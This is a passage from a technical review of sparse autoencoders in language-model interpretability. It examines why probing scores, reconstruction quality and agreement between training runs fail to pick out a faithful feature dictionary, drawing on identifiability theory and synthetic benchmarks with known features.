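In the last row, a probe on a single random latent is right on 86% of examples. Much of this accuracy comes from the size of the dictionary, since a typical latent from the same dictionary is barely better than a coin flip. Korznikov and colleagues also think size alone can inflate probing scores, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. A probe on several latents can do even better by adding up measurements that each partly align with the concept.

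Random latents can be interpretable for a related reason. With 160 of 73,728 latents active on each token, the average latent fires on about one token in 460. It generally fires only when a token's activation lies unusually far along the latent's encoder direction. Similar texts produce similar activations, so the few texts that make a latent fire probably share a word or a subject, which a language model can describe.

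### SAEs on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs normally on randomised Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, and randomised the rest. A third version was the model as it was before training.

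They also ran a control in which the trained model received a new random vector each time a token occurred, so a repeated word never had the same vector twice. They expected interpretability scores to be at chance in this control.

For each SAE, a language model described 100 latents and then used the descriptions to judge whether the words marked in a text had activated the latent. The control scored close to chance. The SAEs on randomised models scored much closer to those on trained models than to the control, especially at the larger sizes. Reconstruction also did not clearly distinguish the SAEs on randomised models from those on trained models.

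The latents from random networks were different in kind, however, and mostly responded to one token or a few. In one fully randomised model, the examples that most activated one latent were about Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. The latent was evidently responding to the token "Stark", but its automatic description was of people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only that description could think the random network had a concept of authority.

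Heap and colleagues measured this difference by how widely each latent's activity spread across tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in trained models but not in random ones. Only trained models had latents that responded to many different words and still fitted their descriptions well.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may simply preserve structure that is already in the text. Suppose that a network's input fits the superposition formula apart from some noise, so that $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{s} + \text{noise}$, with the feature directions in $\mathbf{D}$ and their strengths in $\mathbf{s}$. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $\mathbf{W}$ gives

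$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\,\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{W}\,\text{noise}.$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active, so an SAE can still find them. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions. In small experiments with random two-layer networks, Heap and colleagues found that these functions didn't destroy the sparse structure and might add to it.

This means that the latents from a random network aren't necessarily wrong. The network does pass on the identity of the current word, and Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might be describing this simple computation faithfully. But a high interpretability score is not a sign that the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap and colleagues did not train probes, but a latent for a single word would do well at predicting any label that can be inferred from that word.

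Other experiments found clearer differences between trained and random networks. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smallest models. Heap and colleagues mention chess experiments in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They think language may be unusual because a word such as "serendipitous" is both rare and meaningful by itself, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork doesn't have to be rare.

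### Medical images and random weights

Task scores did distinguish a random network from trained ones in a study of medical images. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used the vectors that three networks produced for 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. The networks were BiomedParse, which specialises in biomedical images; DINOv3, a general image model; and a copy of BiomedParse with random weights. For each network, they trained 32 SAEs of different sizes and sparsities on its vectors and tested how well the latents could classify anatomy.

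| Network | Reconstruction (R²) | AUC, dense vectors | AUC, SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse, trained | 0.89–0.94 | 0.907 | 0.82 at best |
| DINOv3, trained | 0.65–0.84 | 0.912 | 0.85 at best |
| BiomedParse, random weights | 0.59–0.92 | not reported | 0.61–0.65 |

The best SAE on the random network explained more variance (R²) than any SAE on DINOv3, yet its latents were much worse at classifying anatomy. SAE latents from the random network reached an AUC of 0.61 to 0.65, compared with 0.82 and 0.85 for those from the trained networks. The trained networks' dense vectors reached 0.91, but they are a less fair comparison because they come from a trained network and don't pass through an SAE.

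A task score can therefore rule out some dictionaries that reconstruction quality can't. If someone proposed the random network's latents as the features of a model that recognises organs, their reconstruction would look fine, but their low AUC would be strong evidence against them.

Wesp and colleagues randomised the network and let the SAE learn, so the SAE may have captured the random network's activations faithfully, and the experiment doesn't show that it misdescribed them. If a dense probe on the random network's vectors also reached only about 0.65, the vectors themselves would lack information about anatomy that a linear probe can use, and the SAE would not be the cause of the low score. Korznikov and colleagues tested the opposite case, a random dictionary on a trained network, and the task score barely changed. A low score can reveal latents that carry little information about the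 label, but random latents that read an informative activation may still score well.

Wesp and colleagues also measured whether the images that activated a latent most strongly showed the same organs. DINOv3's latents scored 0.36 to 0.71 and the random network's scored 0.04 to 0.20, depending on the SAE. This measure separated the two networks much better than automatic descriptions had separated trained from random language models. That may be partly because a random language model still receives whole words, while a random image model receives pixels, and a single pixel carries almost no information about which organ it belongs to. But the latents of BiomedParse, another trained network, scored 0.04 to 0.39, so some of its SAEs did no better than those on the random network.

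### Latents that describe the data

A latent can also score well because it matches an accidental pattern in the data. In one task, Kantamneni and colleagues used probes to tell text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single latent had an AUC of 0.82, although it seemed to fire mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probes used only the last token, and the researchers found that the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space.

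That difference is enough to produce a good score. If a latent is simply on or off, and is on for a share $p$ of the AI texts and a share $q$ of the human texts, counting ties as half gives

$$\text{AUC} = \frac12 + \frac{p-q}{2}.$$

An AUC of 0.82 then requires a difference of 64 percentage points between how often the latent fires on AI texts and on human ones. For example, it might fire at the end of 90% of the AI texts and 26% of the human ones. It would need no information about style, content or authorship.

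The dense probe, a logistic regression, had learned something similar. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied it to 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. The flaw in the data had raised both methods' scores, so comparing the scores would not have revealed the flaw.

Another latent had an AUC of 0.78 at picking out headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, but its automatic description was about strings of numbers, often with mathematical notation. Kantamneni and colleagues considered it spurious. A third had an AUC of 0.989 at recognising places in Italy, but its description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors. In that case, Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the description was wrong and the latent did respond to Italian concepts. When the description and the task don't match, the AUC alone can't show which is misleading.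 One would also have to look at what activates the latent on other text.

Features that describe the data can be useful even if they are not the model's variables. Smith and colleagues, whose question-mark latent had exposed a flaw in their own data, suggest that a researcher could use an SAE on one model to check data for another. Someone about to train a classifier on a large model that has no SAEs could first run the data through Gemma 2 and look for latents that separate the classes suspiciously well. They note that this would work because the researcher is interested in "the properties of the data, not the model". They did not test the idea. If it worked, it would be a practical success for SAEs, but it would provide no evidence about the large model's variables, because the SAE would never have received that model's activations.

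Gemma only processed the texts, and a classifier that Kantamneni and colleagues trained on its activations picked out the AI-written ones. The punctuation latent's AUC of 0.82 therefore does not show that Gemma itself uses punctuation to recognise AI-written text. If someone asked Gemma directly who wrote a text, it might rely on word choice or something else. A researcher who assumed that it relied on punctuation would expect its answer to change when they deleted the final full stop, and could easily be wrong.

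The latent might still match one of Gemma's true variables. Tracking whether a sentence has just ended helps predict the next token, and later layers may well use a variable for that. The latent would then be a faithful punctuation feature but still the wrong explanation of how the model recognises AI-written text. Its AUC on the authorship task is not evidence for either reading.

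## Why task scores cannot pick out one dictionary

The frozen baselines scored fairly well with random directions, but task scores would not identify a single dictionary even among much better ones. Two dictionaries with different features can both reconstruct every activation exactly. They can tie on some tasks, and which one scores higher on the others can depend on the task.

### Consistent dictionaries and correct ones

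Choosing between such dictionaries on other grounds requires knowing whether the activations and the training objective single one out. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) distinguishes two versions of this property.

A type of SAE has statistical identifiability if independent trainings agree. Suppose two SAEs of the same design train separately on unlimited data from the same source. Call their latents $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{z}'$ and their decoder matrices $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{W}'$. The design is nearly identifiable if, for almost every activation,

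$$\|\mathbf{z} - \Pi\mathbf{z}'\| \le \varepsilon_z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\mathbf{W} - \mathbf{W}'\Pi^{\top}\| \le \varepsilon_W,$$

where $\Pi$ only reorders the latents and flips signs, and the two tolerances are small.

Structural identifiability also requires every training run to arrive at the variables that generated the data, up to the same harmless changes. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) contrasts representations that are consistent with ones that are consistently "correct".

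Correct dictionaries must be consistent with each other. If every run's latents lie within $\varepsilon$ of the generating variables, then by the triangle inequality any two runs lie within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. If two runs differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, at least one of them is more than $\varepsilon$ from the generating variables. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, since all runs could learn the same wrong latents.

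Researchers can measure agreement between runs on any model, but correctness only when they know the generating variables. Even a structurally identifiable dictionary might not be faithful, because a model may not use the variables that generated its data.

### Mixing the latents

Consider a linear probe that may use every latent, with no penalty on its weights. Replace the latents $\mathbf{z}$ with mixtures $\mathbf{M}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{M}$ is any invertible matrix. Then

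$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z} + c \;=\; (\mathbf{M}^{-\top}\mathbf{w})\cdot(\mathbf{M}\mathbf{z}) + c,$$

so every probe on the original latents has a counterpart on the mixtures that gives each text the same score. For example, replace a "dog" latent and a "cat" latent with their sum and their difference. A probe for dogs can add half of the sum to half of the difference and get the original "dog" latent back. The best achievable AUC is the same for both versions on every possible label, so no collection of tasks could favour one over the other.

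When there are fewer training examples than latents, many sets of weights fit the training data equally well, and the set that the training procedure finds may depend on the mixing. That dependence comes from how the procedure selects among those sets and from the size of the training set.

An L2 penalty on the weights removes part of this freedom but still allows rotations. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) proves this for ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. Ridge probes trained on an SAE's reconstructions make the same predictions as probes trained on the original activations, for every possible label, exactly when the reconstructions are a rotated or mirrored copy of the activations. The model's later layers can't adjust to a rotation as a newly trained probe can, so a reconstruction could preserve every ridge probe's predictions and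 still be useless to the model.

A $k$-sparse probe can distinguish dictionaries that a full probe can't, because only reordering and rescaling the latents leaves the functions it can fit unchanged. With $k = 1$, it can read "dog" from the original latent. The sum does not separate dogs from cats, and the difference can miss a text that mentions both animals, because their strengths cancel. But which dictionary scores higher depends on the labels. If the label were "mentions a dog or a cat", the sum would be the better latent.

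Task scores would favour the right dictionary if the task labels matched the model's own variables, but writing those labels would require already knowing the variables, and then the SAE would not be needed to find them.

### A parent feature and its child

Sparse probes can rank two perfect dictionaries in opposite orders even when one of them is clearly sparser. Suppose that 40% of texts mention an animal and that half of these mention a dog. The model represents "animal" by a direction $\mathbf{u}$ and adds a direction $\mathbf{v}$ when the animal is a dog. "Animal" is the parent feature and "dog" is its child, which never appears without it. One dictionary keeps the two directions separate, while the other has merged them into a single "dog" direction:

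| Text | Share | Activation | Active latents, separate {u, v} | Active latents, merged {u, u+v} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No animal | 60% | 0 | none | none |
| Another animal | 20% | u | u | u |
| Dog | 20% | u + v | u and v | u+v |

Both dictionaries reconstruct everything perfectly. The separate one uses 0.6 latents per text on average, and the merged one uses 0.4. If all dictionary directions have length 1 and $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are at right angles, the SAE's activity penalty is also lower for the merged dictionary, at $0.48\lambda$ instead of $0.6\lambda$, so training will favour it.

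Each dictionary now gets a probe that may use only one latent. Balanced accuracy averages the share of positives and the share of negatives that a classifier gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Label | Separate {u, v} | Merged {u, u+v} | Dense probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any animal | 1.0 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
| An animal other than a dog | 0.875 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dog | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The merged dictionary does badly on "any animal" because neither of its latents fires on both dogs and other animals. At best, it finds half of the positives without false alarms. On "an animal other than a dog", the separate dictionary's "animal" latent finds all the positives but also fires on the dogs, which are a quarter of the negatives. The dense probe measures along $\mathbf{u}$ for the first label and along $\mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v}$ for the second, and classifies both correctly.

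The average over a benchmark then depends on which labels its designers chose. The separate dictionary gains 0.25 on each task like "any animal" and loses 0.125 on each task like "an animal other than a dog", so it has the higher average only if the second kind of task is less than twice as common as the first. With two latents, both dictionaries solve all three tasks, because the merged latents are an invertible mixture of the separate ones.

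None of these scores depends on what the model's later layers do. If those layers read "animal" along $\mathbf{u}$ whether or not the animal is a dog, the separate dictionary is the faithful one. If they handle dogs and other animals as two unrelated cases, the merged dictionary describes them better. The activations are the same in both cases, so all the probe scores are too.

#### Feature absorption

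The merged dictionary's "animal" latent, which does not fire on dogs, is an example of feature absorption. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a case from earlier work in which a latent for words that start with L may not fire on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. Someone who looked only at texts that activate the L latent would have no reason to suspect that it misses some L words.

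Absorption could help explain why the probes in Kantamneni and colleagues' study kept improving as they used more latents. If many children have absorbed a parent's direction, a probe for the parent needs each child's latent to cover the inputs where the parent's own latent fails to fire.

The example simplifies real activations by giving every feature a strength of 1. If the strengths of "animal" and "dog" varied independently, the merged dictionary would usually need both of its latents to reconstruct a dog text, so it would no longer use fewer latents. It would still have the lower activity penalty as long as "animal" was at least as strong as "dog". Capping the number of active latents in an SAE therefore encourages merging less than penalising total activity does.

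### Equal error and sparsity, opposite rankings

Real SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly, and researchers often compare them at matched error and sparsity. Deshpande's Proposition 1 shows that matching these two quantities does not determine which SAE serves a given task better. For every strength of the ridge penalty, there are two reconstructions with the same squared error, the same number of active latents and the same average effect on probes, and each preserves some label better than the other does.

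Which of two SAEs distorts a probe's output less can depend on the label, even when both SAEs have the same sparsity and reconstruction error. Suppose two texts have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). One SAE reconstructs them as (1.5, 0) and (0, 1), and another as (1, 0) and (0, 1.5). Each SAE uses one latent per text and has a total squared error of 0.25. A ridge probe is trained to output 1 on the first text and 0 on the second. With the penalty that Deshpande uses, a probe on the original activations outputs 0.5 on the first text, because the penalty shrinks its weights. A probe on the first SAE's reconstructions outputs 0.69, and one on the second SAE's outputs 0.5. The squared differences from the original probe's output are 0.037 for the first SAE and 0 for the second, and these values swap if the labels are swapped.

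The proposition is narrower than the parent and child example in two ways. Its two SAEs have the same dictionary and differ only in how strongly they activate its latents. The effect also depends on the probe's penalty, since an unpenalized probe could undo the stretching by adjusting a weight. The proposition shows that error and sparsity do not determine activation strengths, but it does not prove that two different dictionaries are equally good.

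Deshpande also trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with an extra loss term that rewards preserving ridge predictions. Over three pairs of runs, the term reduced the distortion of predictions by 10.6% to 11.4% without making reconstruction worse. But in a test on one pair of SAEs for a Pythia model, probes on a few latents did not improve. So an SAE can keep more of the information linear probes use without concentrating concepts in fewer latents.

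### When sparsity does determine the dictionary

Mixing latents arbitrarily usually makes them less sparse, so the demand for sparsity might rule out all dictionaries but one. Mathematicians have known for some time that it can. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider activations of the form $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{a}$, where the columns of $\mathbf{F}$ are $m$ feature directions and at most $k$ of the strengths in $\mathbf{a}$ are nonzero. Their main condition on the directions is that

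$$\mathbf{F}\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{F}\mathbf{a}' \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{a} = \mathbf{a}' \qquad\text{whenever } \mathbf{a} \text{ and } \mathbf{a}' \text{ have at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

Suppose that no two different sparse combinations of features produce the same activation, and that the data contain enough varied examples of every possible set of $k$ features. Then any dictionary of $m$ directions that reconstructs all the data with at most $k$ active at a time must equal $\mathbf{F}$, up to order and scale.

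With randomly drawn strengths, $k + 1$ examples of each set of $k$ active features are enough. But a dictionary of 16,384 features with 80 active at once has more than $10^{218}$ such sets, and researchers typically train SAEs on hundreds of millions to billions of tokens. Far fewer examples might be enough, since the theorem gives a sufficient number, not a necessary one. The requirement to see every combination is a harder problem, because many concepts in language imply others. Every dog is an animal, for example, so no amount of text will contain a combination that includes "dog" but not "animal".

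The parent and child example shows that, without it, a dictionary can be statistically identifiable and still wrong. If there are two latents and only one can be active at a time, each of the nonzero activations, $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$, must be a multiple of a single dictionary direction, so the two directions have to be $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$. Every training run that reconstructs the data will find this merged dictionary, even if the model's variables are "animal" and "dog".

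The theorem that Nelson and colleagues prove for SAEs has a similar limitation. They show that two SAEs will nearly agree if they reconstruct accurately, if the directions active together are close enough to right angles, and if the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. (After the paper's acceptance, they found an assumption about the variety of latent strengths too weak and replaced it.) The theorem requires that, for each latent, two texts can share that latent and no other. Both latents of the merged dictionary meet this requirement, but the "dog" latent of the separate dictionary does not, because any two dog texts also share "animal". Nelson and colleagues state that they cannot claim their SAEs recover the process that generated the data.

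They also prove that identical dictionaries don't guarantee identical latents. Suppose a dictionary contains four different directions in the same plane. One encoder could reconstruct every point in the plane from one pair of directions, and another encoder could do so from the other pair. Two runs could then have identical dictionaries and equally good reconstructions while different latents fire on the same text, so a sparse probe would receive different inputs from each run.

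#### What an optimal SAE recovers

Uniqueness theorems describe dictionaries that reconstruct the data, regardless of how they are found. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses what an SAE finds when it minimises its own loss. The paper uses a simplified SAE that has no offsets or activity penalty and encodes and decodes with the same weights. If the overlapping feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true directions minimise this SAE's loss, but the latents can still be wrong.

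In one of their examples, which breaks Hillar and Sommer's condition, three features share two dimensions. Feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 point in opposite directions along the other. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, features 2 and 3 mostly cancel, and the activation is (0.5, 0.2). The SAE assigns them strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, so feature 2, the strongest, appears weaker than feature 1, and feature 3 appears inactive. No other method could have done better from the activation alone, because both sets of strengths produce the same activation.

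Cui and colleagues prove that the SAE recovers every feature when the features are extremely sparse, meaning that almost no activation contains more than one. They also prove that this solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. They assume that features occur independently of one another, which excludes parent and child features. SAEs for language models usually have dozens or hundreds of active latents per token. If the true number of active features is anywhere near that, the theorem does not cover these SAEs.

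#### A theory with more room for true features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the most optimistic recent result. Hillar and Sommer compare only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, which leaves open whether a smaller or sparser one might also fit. Peng and colleagues assume that a model's representations are exact sums of at most $K$ features and that every combination of $K$ features occurs with enough variety. They prove that, under these assumptions, no other dictionary can describe the representations exactly with fewer than $K$ active features, and one with fewer features in total must sometimes use at least $2K$ of them at once.

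In their example, someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, this person needs another word meaning "without the pavement", so they use two words anyway. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" work better once the two sometimes appear apart. A word for "dog" can include the meaning "animal" without this problem, because every dog is an animal and nobody needs to describe a dog that isn't one.

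Peng and colleagues address such hierarchies in another theorem, about SAEs too small to hold every feature. It predicts that SAEs with a suitable number of active latents recover the most common features first, and that large enough ones contain both parent and child features.

### How well separate runs agree

In practice, SAEs are far from statistically identifiable. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

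Two training runs of an SAE with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Two runs of an SAE with about 33,000 latents on Pythia 160M shared 42%, and after nine runs about 35% of latents had no counterpart in any other run. Many of the unshared latents were interpretable, judging by a language model's descriptions of them. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and the closest latent in the other run was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a full list of the features the model uses.

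The figure varies widely with the SAE's design and training. SAEs with an activity penalty agreed more than those that keep a fixed number of latents active, and earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of latents shared. Larger dictionaries agreed less, while longer training increased agreement. Since absorption tends to get worse with longer training, Paulo and Belrose doubt that it is the main cause of the disagreement. Their doubt makes sense because, in the parent and child example, absorption makes every run wrong in the same way, so comparing runs would not detect it.

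#### Scores that do not follow the features

Probing scores can stay about the same when the dictionary changes, so they cannot identify the right one. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens and used the same matching rule to compare each with the one trained on the most data (the reference). For one design on Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens shared 2.2% of its features with the reference, the one trained on 25 million shared 17%, and the one trained on 50 million shared 29%. Yet probes on a single latent remained about as accurate as on the reference, and the SAEs trained on less data sometimes did better.

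The low-data SAEs partly resembled the reference. At 5 million tokens, matching latents by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of them, and the average similarity between paired decoder directions was 0.45, far above what chance would give in 2,304 dimensions. But latents paired at middling similarity can respond to quite different things. In one pair from another SAE design, the low-data latent responded to medical topics and its partner to mathematical expressions and code. Two of the three pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same latent number in both SAEs, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If so, runs with different starting weights would probably agree even less.

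Nelson and colleagues provide a similar comparison on Pythia 160M. They trained four designs several times each, with 4,096 latents of which 40 were active. "Overlap" is the number of latents active in both of two runs divided by the number active in either, after matching:

| SAE design | Overlap of active latents between runs | Sparse probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, keeps the 40 largest latents | 0.398 | 0.909 |
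| Allows negative latents | 0.631 | 0.906 |
| Also keeps co-active directions near right angles | 0.526 | 0.907 |
| Also has a multi-step encoder | 0.375 | 0.908 |

An overlap of 0.375 means that two runs share about 22 of their 40 active latents, and 0.631 means they share about 31. The probing scores differ by at most 0.003 and, if anything, are lower where the overlap is higher. A design's probing score therefore does not show how reproducible its latents are.

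#### Which features disagree

The disagreement between runs may be less damaging than it seems. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, a 2026 study of many models and SAE designs, estimates how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in another run. It finds that stable features carry most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones carry little. Even if 70% of a dictionary's features were missing from other runs, the shared features could still carry most of that information. This would also help explain why the scores change so little.

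Ghosh and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the unstable features tend to cluster in small subspaces that reappear from run to run. For example, two runs might span the same plane with different pairs of directions. This is the ambiguity from the mixing argument, confined to a small part of the activation. A probe with access to all the latents in such a cluster would do equally well with either pair. Both runs would capture the same information but divide it into features differently, and a claim about individual true variables depends on that division.

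### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even if every run of one SAE design agreed, someone would still have to choose the dictionary's size. In their work on canonical units, Leask and colleagues tested what changes with size by moving latents between SAEs, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs on GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two on Gemma 2 2B. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already had that information and now counts it twice.

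Both happened on GPT-2. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so the smaller dictionaries were incomplete. More similar latents mostly increased the error, and could replace one or more of the smaller SAE's latents. Some were finer versions of a single latent, as when a latent for base64 text splits into separate ones for letters, digits and encoded text. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents, which suggests that the larger SAE had combined features, as "blue" and "square" combine into "blue square".

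A larger dictionary is therefore more complete, but its features are not necessarily closer to basic units. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. This is sensible advice for someone with a task, but it means the most suitable dictionary for the same model can differ between tasks.

Peng and colleagues found more continuity. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Most pairs of these datasets shared none of their main directions of variation, and no pair shared more than 15%.

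They also tested their prediction about parents and children on hierarchies of word prefixes, places and biological species. Every level of each hierarchy was easiest to find in one of the two largest SAEs. Some parent features became harder to find as the dictionary grew, then easier again at larger sizes. A researcher who stopped at a medium-sized SAE would have concluded that those parents had split permanently.

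These results are good evidence that sparse dictionaries converge on something, and they weaken the view that the features simply depend on the chosen dictionary size. However, 30% of the features in the smaller SAEs lack a match in at least one larger SAE. The results also come from vectors for whole texts, so they may not apply to the token-by-token activations that the probing studies used.

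## What happens when the true features are known

Comparing dictionaries with each other can show that they agree, but not that their features are the true ones. To test that, researchers need activations whose true features they already know. The easiest way is to construct the activations themselves. They choose the feature directions, decide which features are active in each example, and add them up as in the superposition formula. Then they train SAEs on the activations alone. They can measure how many of the true features each SAE recovers and how well it scores on tasks, and check whether SAEs that recover more features also score higher.

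### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

Many earlier tests of this kind used fewer than ten independent features. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. On average, 34 features are active in each example. The most common features are active in about 40% of examples and the rarest in about 1 in 2,000.

Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which each parent has four children. A child can be active only when its parent is, and only one of the four can be active at a time, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The features also have weak random correlations. Their directions overlap, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15 between a feature and its closest neighbour. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of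 Gemma 2 2B.

The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that SAEs for language models also have fewer latents than the model has features. An ideal SAE would therefore contain a quarter of the features and no mixtures.

Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) concerns directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then takes the average:

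$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{\text{pairs }(i,j)} |\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{f}_i|,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $\mathbf{f}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and both have length 1. A perfect dictionary scores 1, and random directions would score at most about 0.15.

The other score is F1, which measures whether each latent is active at the right times. Precision $P$ is the share of a latent's activations in which its best-matching feature is present. Recall $R$ is the share of the feature's appearances in which the latent is active. Then

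$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

averaged over all latents. Both scores are necessary. If someone shuffled the directions among the latents, the MCC would stay the same, since the set of directions would be the same, but the latents would be active for the wrong features and F1 would collapse.

### Latents against supervised probes

None of the five SAE designs exceeded an F1 of about 0.88. The best was the Matryoshka design, which trains increasingly large groups of latents, from the first few up to the full dictionary, so that each group can reconstruct the activation on its own. Dense probes that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained to detect the 4,096 most common features averaged an F1 of 0.974.

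The comparison somewhat favours the probes. Each probe had labels and a threshold tuned for the highest F1, while a latent counted as active whenever it was above zero. But several explanations for SAEs' poor results on language models don't apply here, because each label is exactly one true feature. It can't depend on many variables or differ from the model's own concept. A perfect dictionary with a perfect encoder would have an F1 of 1 and beat the dense probes. Apart from the choice of threshold, the SAEs lost because they had not learned the features properly.

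However, most of the comparisons on language models used AUC, and by that measure even a perfect dictionary could hardly have beaten the dense probes. Their average AUC was 0.9999, so the largest possible lead was 0.0001. The probes were trained on well over a million examples, and true features might help more when labels are scarce. Still, this result supports Kantamneni and colleagues' remark that a basis of true representations might have only a mild advantage over ordinary probes.

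Changing the number of active latents did not solve the problem. SAEs with more active latents missed fewer appearances of their features but had more false alarms.

Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on both recovery scores. These SAEs choose their latents one at a time, subtracting each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. The researchers think the more flexible encoder exploited accidental overlaps between directions. Barin-Pacela and colleagues had found that a multi-step method reads activations very well when given the true dictionary, but using such a method during training evidently doesn't guarantee that an SAE will learn that dictionary.

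### Probing scores and true recovery

If probing scores are evidence of faithfulness, SAEs that recover more of the true features should have higher scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested this for several SAEBench measures. He trained 35 SAEs on the artificial activations, using five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and evaluated each on 92 classification tasks.

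Some tasks were to determine whether a single feature was active. Others involved a combination of two or three, because a human concept may correspond to several features. For example, a model might represent the letter L as two features, one for the capital and one for the lower case. Chanin assumed the SAEs would not learn features outside the 4,096 most common, and some tasks used only these rarer features as a control.

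The table shows rank correlations between probing accuracy and MCC. A value of 1 means the two scores rank the SAEs in the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the opposite order.

| Label | 1 latent | 4 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of common and rarer features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
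| One rarer feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Combination of rarer features (control) | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

This is evidence in favour of probing. When the label involves features that an SAE of this size could have learned, SAEs with better directions tend to have better probes. The correlations with F1 were weaker, even though a probe uses only the latents' activity and never their directions. Most were between 0.3 and 0.5, and the correlation for single common features with 16 latents was −0.22. Chanin points out that a probe can learn its own threshold for each latent, so a latent that is active too often does little harm to the probe's performance.

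Probing scores also get close to their maximum long before the dictionary is right. With 16 latents and a single common feature as the label, accuracy was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, so a perfect dictionary could have scored at most one percentage point higher than nearly all of them. Yet MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, and even a cosine similarity of 0.79 means an angle of about 38° between a latent and its feature.

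Balanced test data are part of the reason. Suppose a feature is present in 1 of every 300 activations, and a probe correctly classifies 99% of the activations with the feature and 99% of those without it. Its accuracy on balanced data is 0.99. But among 30,000 ordinary activations, it would detect the feature in 99 of the 100 that have it and raise 299 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its detections would be correct.

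A probe can also succeed on a feature that the dictionary lacks. When Chanin repeated the test on data whose features were active 1.5 times as often, the correlation for single rarer features rose to 0.73. Features that appear more often are easier to infer from latents correlated with them. A good probe score on a label therefore doesn't show that the dictionary has a latent for it, even if better dictionaries score higher on average.

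#### Shuffled directions and noisy scores

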